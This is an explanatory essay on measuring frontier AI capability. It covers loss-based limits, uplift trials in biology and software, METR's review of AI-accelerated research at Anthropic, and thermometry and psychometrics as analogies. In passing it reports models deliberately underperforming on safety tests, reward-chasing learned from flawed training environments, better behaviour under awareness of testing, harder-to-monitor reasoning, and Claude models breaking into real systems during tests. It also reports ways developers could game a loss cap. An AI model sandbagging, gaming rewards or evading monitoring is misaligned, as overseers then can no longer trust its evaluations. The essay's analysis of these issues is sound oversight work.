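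Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss doesn't include the effect of reinforcement learning.

To show this, Kaplan compares loss with an internal capability index. Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch AI's public one, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and added hundreds of its own benchmarks. The internal scores cover about 300 models. They are not directly comparable with the public scores because few results connect the two sets of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162 on Epoch's scale and 169.9 on Anthropic's.

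机器之心 gives the following pairs. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
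| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher despite its higher loss. Loss resembles the body-wave readings that seismologists took from only the first 5 seconds of a great earthquake, because both measurements end before the process that determines the size has finished.

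METR's time horizons support the same conclusion as the benchmark index Kaplan uses to judge loss. This second source helps because one might object to judging loss by benchmarks, which the new measure should replace. Time horizons grew many times over between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and the later GPT-5.2. Something other than pretraining must have produced most of the growth in time horizons.

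Loss ranks models more accurately when their later training was similar. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss mostly goes with a higher score. One exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. The size of the gain for a given fall in loss also varies. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points, while from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006 and the score rose by only 2 points.

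Changes in the pace of loss and capability don't match either. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat when Epoch's public index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links that acceleration to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed the first acceleration and probably overestimated the second.

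Pachocki could answer that he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and that o1 and o3 came with the introduction of a new training method, which happens rarely. The pairs in the table show that loss can't be the only measure, but they don't show how well a loss limit would work now that every leading developer uses reinforcement learning heavily.

### How fast capability rises at a fixed loss

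Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to answer that question with models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on recent text that none of them could have seen, and adjusted it for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear formula:

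$$\text{index score} = c_0 - c_1 \times \text{loss} + c_2 \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c_2$ is the yearly gain in score on Epoch's public index for models with the same loss. Its estimated value is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

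Ivanov's work also bears on Ord's doubt, because he measured loss separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous set. The three measures agreed closely, and his result hardly depended on which one he used. This makes it less likely that the use of code explains OpenAI's curve, though OpenAI may have increased its emphasis on code more than the open-weight developers did.

If the result applies to the leading companies, a perfect cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov treats that as the most a cap could achieve and doubts whether the result does apply to them. Developers under a cap would move people and compute into later training, which would raise the 6.9-point figure. But early gains from reinforcement learning may have been unusually easy, in which case the figure would fall over time.

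The estimate is also statistically fragile. Loss tends to fall with release date, so their effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. Release date stands in for every improvement other than loss, including any training aimed at the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov found that narrower selections, such as models from one lab, could change the result more, although 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

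### Gaming a limit on loss

Companies usually have a reason to make their models look good on a test, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make the base model look worse. The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that they could do this with almost no downside. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a developer could let it rise and recover the performance later.

Ivanov gives an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text with a Z, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. A less obvious trick would also matter. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to a symbol that makes up one token in a thousand. Each appearance adds about 20.7 to the sum of logarithms, which raises the average loss by 0.02, roughly a year of OpenAI's progress at the pace before 2026.

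Developers could also raise the loss without any plan to deceive. 机器之心 reports several of Kaplan's examples:

- changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining
- adding other training objectives, or using a method such as text diffusion that does not minimise cross-entropy
- leaving a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test text

A company that wanted to look weaker on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks an auditor would find the lie more easily. This advantage is only partial, because models have already underperformed on purpose in some safety tests, and a company could report results from a poor scaffold.

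Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. But Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a developer sabotages it deliberately. An inspector with access to the base model could catch crude tricks by testing it on many kinds of text, including text the developer did not choose. Choices about learning rates and objectives would be harder to police, because developers have good reasons to vary them.

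### The risk of pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third drawback is about how a limit on pretraining would affect safety. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they might take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They could even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

Reinforcement learning has its own risk because a model learns whatever the grading rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of the task. Some recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Kaplan also reports that successive Claude models have tended to generalise better from alignment training when their base models were stronger.

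As evidence, Anthropic published scores from automated audits of four models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. They improved from Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to Fable 5.2, the largest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The four models also have different bases, so comparing them doesn't directly test the fear that a limit would lead to more reinforcement learning on the same base. Testing that would require varying the amount of reinforcement learning.

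OpenAI worries about the opposite, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. It found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts much of this evidence but replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor.

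OpenAI is therefore more worried about a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, and Anthropic about a model that has learned to chase rewards. Neither has shown that its preferred limit would reduce one danger without increasing the other.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that cover the finished model. 机器之心 lists these measures as a capability index measured after all training is complete, internal tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, oversight of AI agents and the division of compute between uses.

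The capability index would show the jump from GPT-4o to o3, but it brings back the problems of benchmarks. Outsiders also can't reproduce the scores, because most of the tests are internal. Both companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check the tests and measure loss on text they choose.

Anthropic has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which developers would wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research. This would leave time for safety tests at the point when the model could start to speed up the development of its successors. Stein-Perlman also favours delays but would prefer caps on compute. He argues that limits on individual models are a poor way to slow progress, because developers keep discovering better algorithms while they wait. If the limit ended or someone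 stole the algorithms, much of the postponed progress could arrive at once.

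## Uplift trials: measuring the effect on people's work

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. It measures how much the model changes what people can do, whereas benchmarks, training compute and loss describe the model itself. Seismologists make a similar distinction when they record the intensity of shaking in each town separately from the earthquake's magnitude. A trial's result depends on who the people are, what they are trying to do and what other help they have.

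### How a trial works

Researchers choose an outcome that matters, recruit people and decide at random who may use the model. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might be keener or more skilled than the others, and the researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the model. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed with the model and a share $p_0$ succeed without it, researchers can report the effect in two ways:

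$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{difference} = p_1 - p_0$$

Success rates that rise from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both double, but the first rise adds one success per 100 people who try and the second adds 40. When a trial measures how long a task takes, researchers compare the times in the same way.

The group without the model usually still has the internet, because an attacker would have it too, so the trial measures what the model adds beyond search engines, textbooks and videos.

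### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They received no instructions or training on the equipment. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

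The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

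Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% without, and those with models typically succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

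The upper end of that interval matters most for a safety case. The trial makes it unlikely that these models multiplied novices' success by more than about 2.6, but it can't show that they had no effect.

By then, leading models already outperformed experts on written biology tests. In the lab, though, they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, can't recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for analysis. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

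Novices gained far more when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one virology test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The two studies differ in more than the setting, but together they are a good reason not to treat uplift on written questions as uplift in a laboratory.

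### Experienced software developers

METR's first trial with software developers ran from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and outside experts had forecast a speedup of 38% to 39%, according to a summary of METR's work published by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown.

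METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates beside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 who had been in the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 newcomers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

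Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

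Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five still take 10 hours and the other five take 2, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the total for the remaining six falls from 60 hours to 52, and the measured saving is 13%.

An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The correction is based on the effects METR observed, so it would miss developers who gained much more than anyone in the trial.

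Recording time had also become harder, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while one was running. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. Using the same tasks for everyone would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but people could still refuse to take part. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make refusals more common.

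Time saved is also an incomplete measure of useful work. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by AI agents that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Someone has to find and fix the faults in such code, which may help explain why good benchmark scores coincided with slower work in 2025.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

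A trial at an AI company would require some researchers to work without AI for months. METR instead compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. An observational study like this has no control group, so anything else that changed over the same period can distort the result.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study that METR's staff carried out over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

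The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, the one Kaplan compared with loss. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

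The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Epoch's index has the same weakness. METR studied a consequence of AI, faster research, but measured it largely with a benchmark index, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

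Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. When the unreleased models are included, a lasting change in pace looks more likely.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. One researcher said the largest of these was probably hiring.

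Estimates of how much AI helps individual employees are much higher. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, given how wrong the developers in 2025 had been about their own speed. After a similar claim about Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the company had put to its staff and how long they had spent answering.

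Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on output rather than opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and from this he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Even a correct figure for individuals would not measure the pace of the whole company, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

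### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

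Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but it leaves a large gap, because the withheld material includes the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

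In an earlier report, published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

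### Where uplift measures reach their own limits

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio in a trial can't exceed $1/p_0$. In the biology trial, 55% of people without models grew the cells, so even a perfect model couldn't have raised the ratio above 1.8. A harder task raises that ceiling, but then few people in either group succeed, as happened with the core tasks. Like a benchmark, a trial needs tasks of the right difficulty, and they are hard to replace halfway through the trial.

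Measuring how long tasks take avoids the ceiling, because a task that took 10 hours can always take less. The method fails when people refuse to work without AI, which becomes more common as AI gets more useful. The people who gain the most from AI are also more likely to refuse. METR's developer trial therefore became less reliable around the time its results would have been most interesting.

Trials are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 when the biology trial was more than half over, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended and the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models can do.

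Capability scores can help developers apply a trial's result to later models. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If a trial finds little uplift from one model, and a new model scores no higher on relevant tests, the new model probably gives little uplift as well. But this works only if the tests can still tell the two models apart. Once the tests are saturated, the developer needs a new trial.

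Choosing a control group also becomes harder as models spread. Suppose a new model helps an attacker no more than models that anyone can already download. A trial that compares it with those models would find no uplift, but one that compares it with the internet alone might find a lot. The first trial helps show whether releasing this model adds to the danger, and the second helps show how much danger AI has created overall. Several releases could each add very little danger but together add a lot.

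Finally, uplift is defined by what a person achieves, so it is a poor measure of a model acting alone. If someone types a single request and an agent carries out the whole cyberattack, the trial tests the agent, and the participants add little except expense. When Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, nobody had intended to attack those systems, so there was no attacker whose success rate a trial could have measured.

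### Whether uplift predicts harm

Take the harm that a model adds through people who misuse it. A simple way to write it is

$$\text{added harm} = N \times a \times (p_1 - p_0) \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who would attempt an attack, $a$ is the share who can get the model's help despite its safeguards, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attack, given the defences in place. A trial estimates $p_1 - p_0$. A capability score doesn't estimate any of the terms directly, so someone has to guess how it translates into success.

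Forecasts of uplift have been poor. Before the biology trial, specialists and people with a strong forecasting record expected 27% of participants to succeed with models and 12% without. In fact, 5.2% succeeded with models and 6.6% without. In software, experts expected models to save a lot of time, but METR found that they slowed people down. Both cases involve models from 2025 or earlier, and forecasters may have learned from them. Still, they support preferring a trial to a benchmark score when success depends on a person's skill, as in laboratory work.

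The advantage is smaller than it looks from the formula, because no trial measures the real $p_1$ and $p_0$. If an attacker's chance of success were 1 in 10,000 without a model and 2 in 10,000 with one, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 300,000 people in each group. Researchers also have to use safer stand-in tasks, as developers do when they test a model by itself, and assume the model would help about as much with a real attack.

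The biology trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It paid them by the hour for eight weeks, whereas an attacker with a strong motive might continue for years or find an experienced accomplice. Supplying the laboratory and materials makes the trial's result too high as an estimate of an attacker's chances, while the other differences make it too low.

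The remaining terms can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, which reduced $a$ without reducing what the model could do. Software companies reduce $D$ when they fix a flaw before attackers exploit it. A theft of the model's weights could raise $a$ overnight. A high uplift figure or capability score is therefore not a forecast of harm.

When a model causes harm on its own, as is increasingly the case with cyberattacks, $N$ and $a$ don't apply in the same way, and testing the model directly is more informative than a trial with people. Biological attacks still need someone to do the laboratory work, so developers have good reason to pay for trials of biological uplift, and to repeat them when a new model is clearly more capable than the last one tested.

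## The thermometer, and whether capability is a quantity

Seismologists could calculate seismic moment because they already knew how to measure the rigidity of rock, an area and a distance. AI evaluators have no such quantities to combine into a measure of capability. The makers of the first thermometers had none for temperature either. They could tell that one thing was hotter than another but didn't know what a degree of heat was. Scientists still arrived at a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular instrument, so temperature may be a closer parallel to AI capability than earthquake size is.

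### Thermometers that disagreed

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells this story in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes named after the book, reproduces many of its tables. The earliest instruments were thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but not by how much. To add a numerical scale, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Proposed fixed points between 1680 and 1730 included the melting of butter, the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the hottest water a hand could bear.

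Even the temperature at which water boils varied. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water and found that it then boiled at 112°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. Thermometer makers kept boiling as a fixed point by specifying how to measure it, with the thermometer held in the steam at a standard air pressure.

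Thermometers with the same two fixed points still disagreed in between, because fluids expand unevenly. NYU's notes give these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water can even get the order wrong, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C.

At extreme temperatures, the instruments failed altogether. Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120°F. The mercury in his thermometer had frozen, which happens at about −38°F. It had shrunk as it froze, so the thermometer exaggerated the cold, whereas a saturated magnitude understates the size of a great earthquake.

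The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured temperatures too high for a mercury thermometer by how much pieces of clay shrank in a kiln. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 degrees Fahrenheit, which put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F. NYU's notes give the modern value as 2,100 to 2,190°F. Epoch AI also joins its benchmarks by overlap, and Wedgwood's mistake shows how far wrong the upper part of a joined scale can be if the units of its parts vary in size.

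### Checking a scale without knowing the true values

To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, we would need to measure the temperature, which already requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a hidden quantity $X$ from something visible, $Y$, using a law $X = f(Y)$, but we can't test the law without already knowing $X$. An evaluator has the same problem when trying to find out whether a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large a gain in capability as a rise from 150 to 160.

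In 1772, De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so he expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to mix to 40. The mixture read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But he had assumed that it takes the same heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton thought the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, René-Just Haüy thought they must be cooler, and they couldn't settle the question without a thermometer they already trusted.

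Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test in the 1840s. An object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. Regnault's test required almost no theory of heat, but it could only rule instruments out, because air thermometers could have agreed with each other and all been uneven in the same way.

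METR's time horizons do badly on a test of this kind, because changing the task suite moved the estimates by large amounts, down for some models and up for others. Epoch's index does better, since its estimate of the pace of progress hardly changed when researchers dropped benchmarks at random. But the versions they compared shared most of their data, so this was an easier test than Regnault's.

### A scale independent of any fluid

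In 1848, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, described the air thermometer's scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though good enough for practical use. Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, based a new scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between, and not on whether it uses steam or air. According to Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, Émile Clapeyron wrote this for a small temperature difference $dt$ as

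$$\frac{W}{Q} = \frac{dt}{C(t)}$$

where $W$ is the work, $Q$ is the heat and $C(t)$ is the same for every material. Thomson defined his degrees so that a unit of heat falling by one degree would always do the same amount of work. He kept 0 and 100 where they were, but 50 on the air thermometer became 53.3 and 200 became 180.4.

Six years later, he replaced this scale with another. James Joule had persuaded him that an engine turns some of its heat into work, whereas Carnot had thought that all the heat passed through. Thomson now set the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other:

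$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

Scientists still use this scale. Apart from the position of its zero, it agrees with the air thermometer to within half a degree from 0 to 300°C.

Both of Thomson's scales are independent of any substance, but their degrees are of different sizes. With heat and work in the same units, $C(t)$ turns out to be the temperature $T$ on the later scale, so the 1848 temperature $\theta$ is, up to a constant factor,

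$$\theta = \int \frac{dT}{T} = \ln T + \text{constant}$$

The earlier scale is therefore the logarithm of the later one, and puts absolute zero at minus infinity. Epoch's index and METR's horizon are related in nearly the same way. Thermodynamics made temperature independent of the instrument, but Thomson still had to choose between the two scales. He called the assumption behind the later one "more convenient". The later scale agreed closely with existing thermometers and gave the laws of heat and gases a simple form.

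Nobody can build Carnot's perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson corrected real gas thermometers. They forced gas through a narrow opening, measured how much its temperature changed, and calculated how far the gas departed from an ideal one. According to NYU's notes, later physicists made such corrections by putting the air thermometer's reading into the formula in place of the unknown true temperature. The two were close, so the error was small, and they could repeat the calculation with the corrected value. The method was still circular, but each repetition could reduce the error.

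Seismologists had an easier task because their theory of how a slipping fault produces waves came before moment magnitude and didn't depend on the old magnitudes. Thermodynamics grew out of experiments with imperfect thermometers, which it was later used to correct. AI evaluation is closer to thermodynamics, because evaluators would probably have to develop a theory of capability using the benchmarks they want to replace.

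AI evaluators might not need a complete theory before capability could count as a quantity. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits Joseph Black's work of around 1760 with making it possible to tell thermometers from thermoscopes, almost ninety years before Thomson's first scale. Sherry thinks this history is a better guide than the formal theory of measurement to whether mental attributes are quantities.

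### Michell's objection

Temperature proved to be a quantity, but many other things that people can rank may not be. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, equal steps on that scale don't represent equal differences in hardness.

In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) argues that psychologists have never shown that mental abilities differ from hardness in this respect. A ranking requires only that the levels of an attribute fall into a consistent order, while a quantity must also have levels that add up, so that one difference can be twice another. Psychologists can often explain why one test question is harder than another, but no theory explains what would make a question demand exactly twice the ability. Michell calls the field pathological because its members assume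 that abilities are quantities, don't test the assumption and hardly notice making it.

Michell supports this with a paradox about error. Item response theory gets its intervals from probabilities of success. If testers could remove every source of chance, each person would pass every question up to a certain difficulty and fail all the harder ones. The testing would be more precise, but its results would only rank people. In other sciences, a more precise instrument measures a quantity better. Here, removing the error also removes the intervals, which makes Michell suspect that the tests never measured a quantity.

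The paradox matters in practice for language models because developers can remove some of their randomness. A model set to choose the most probable token every time will give nearly the same answer on every run. The paradox doesn't apply to METR's horizon, because METR measures task length by timing people. If a model passed every task shorter than three hours and failed every longer one, METR would know its horizon exactly. But Michell's wider objection still applies, since nobody has shown that an extra hour, or a doubling of hours, always represents the same amount of capability.

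### Replies to Michell

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answer an earlier version of this argument in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accept it as a criticism of older test theory but not of item response theory. Psychologists who use item response theory suppose that an ability is a quantity, work out what pattern of answers to expect, and reject the model if the answers don't fit. This tests several assumptions together, including the existence of a single ability and the shape of the curve relating it to the chance of a correct answer, but scientists rarely test a hypothesis by itself.

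They also point to the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every question has the same slope. It is a probabilistic form of additive conjoint measurement, which can show that two attributes are quantities from only the order of their joint effects. For example, physicists could in principle construct scales for temperature and pressure by seeing which combinations give a gas a larger volume.

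This kind of test can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose three models get these percentage scores:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 80 | 65 | 85 |

C beats A and A beats B on every benchmark, and every model does best on Z and worst on Y. If each score depended only on the model's capability $a$ plus the benchmark's easiness $e$, then A's 60 on Y against B's 55 on X, and B's 70 on Z against C's 65 on Y, would mean

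$$a_A + e_Y > a_B + e_X \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_B + e_Z > a_C + e_Y$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $a_A + e_Z > a_C + e_X$, so A should score higher on Z than C does on X. But A scores 75 and C scores 80. No choice of capabilities, difficulties and a link function shared by all the benchmarks can fit these scores.

Michell regards such tests as useful but second best to a psychological theory that predicted the results, because the tests still draw their evidence from errors. He thinks a good fit proves little when test makers throw out the questions that don't fit. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, a reply to Borsboom and Mellenbergh, he adds that his charge is against psychometricians, not their models. That seems fair, since a model can be testable even if the people who use it seldom test its assumption that the attribute is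 a quantity.

Epoch's index can't rely on the Rasch defence, because it gives each benchmark its own slope. Evaluators could try to assemble questions with equal slopes and run the test above. Unlike psychologists, they can ask fresh copies of a model the same question a thousand times. Borsboom and Mellenbergh note that with people such repetition is only a thought experiment. If the questions passed, evaluators would have a true interval scale for the odds of answering them correctly. But equal steps in those odds might not be equal steps in the ability to write software or plan an attack.

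Another reply is that a ranking is often enough. Some item response models assume only that people with more ability are more likely to answer each question correctly, and that the questions have the same order of difficulty at every level of ability. These models can rank people but can't measure the distances between them, and Michell cites two of their proponents who say that a ranking is sufficient for many uses of tests. A company choosing between two AI models for the same job needs only a ranking, but a ranking can't show whether progress is speeding up.

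### One ability or many

Even a ranking assumes that models differ mainly along one dimension. Much of the benchmark evidence supports this, since Epoch's single capability number per model accounts for most of the variation in scores. But GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index and lower in software engineering. Models that outscored experts on written biology tests also gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory.

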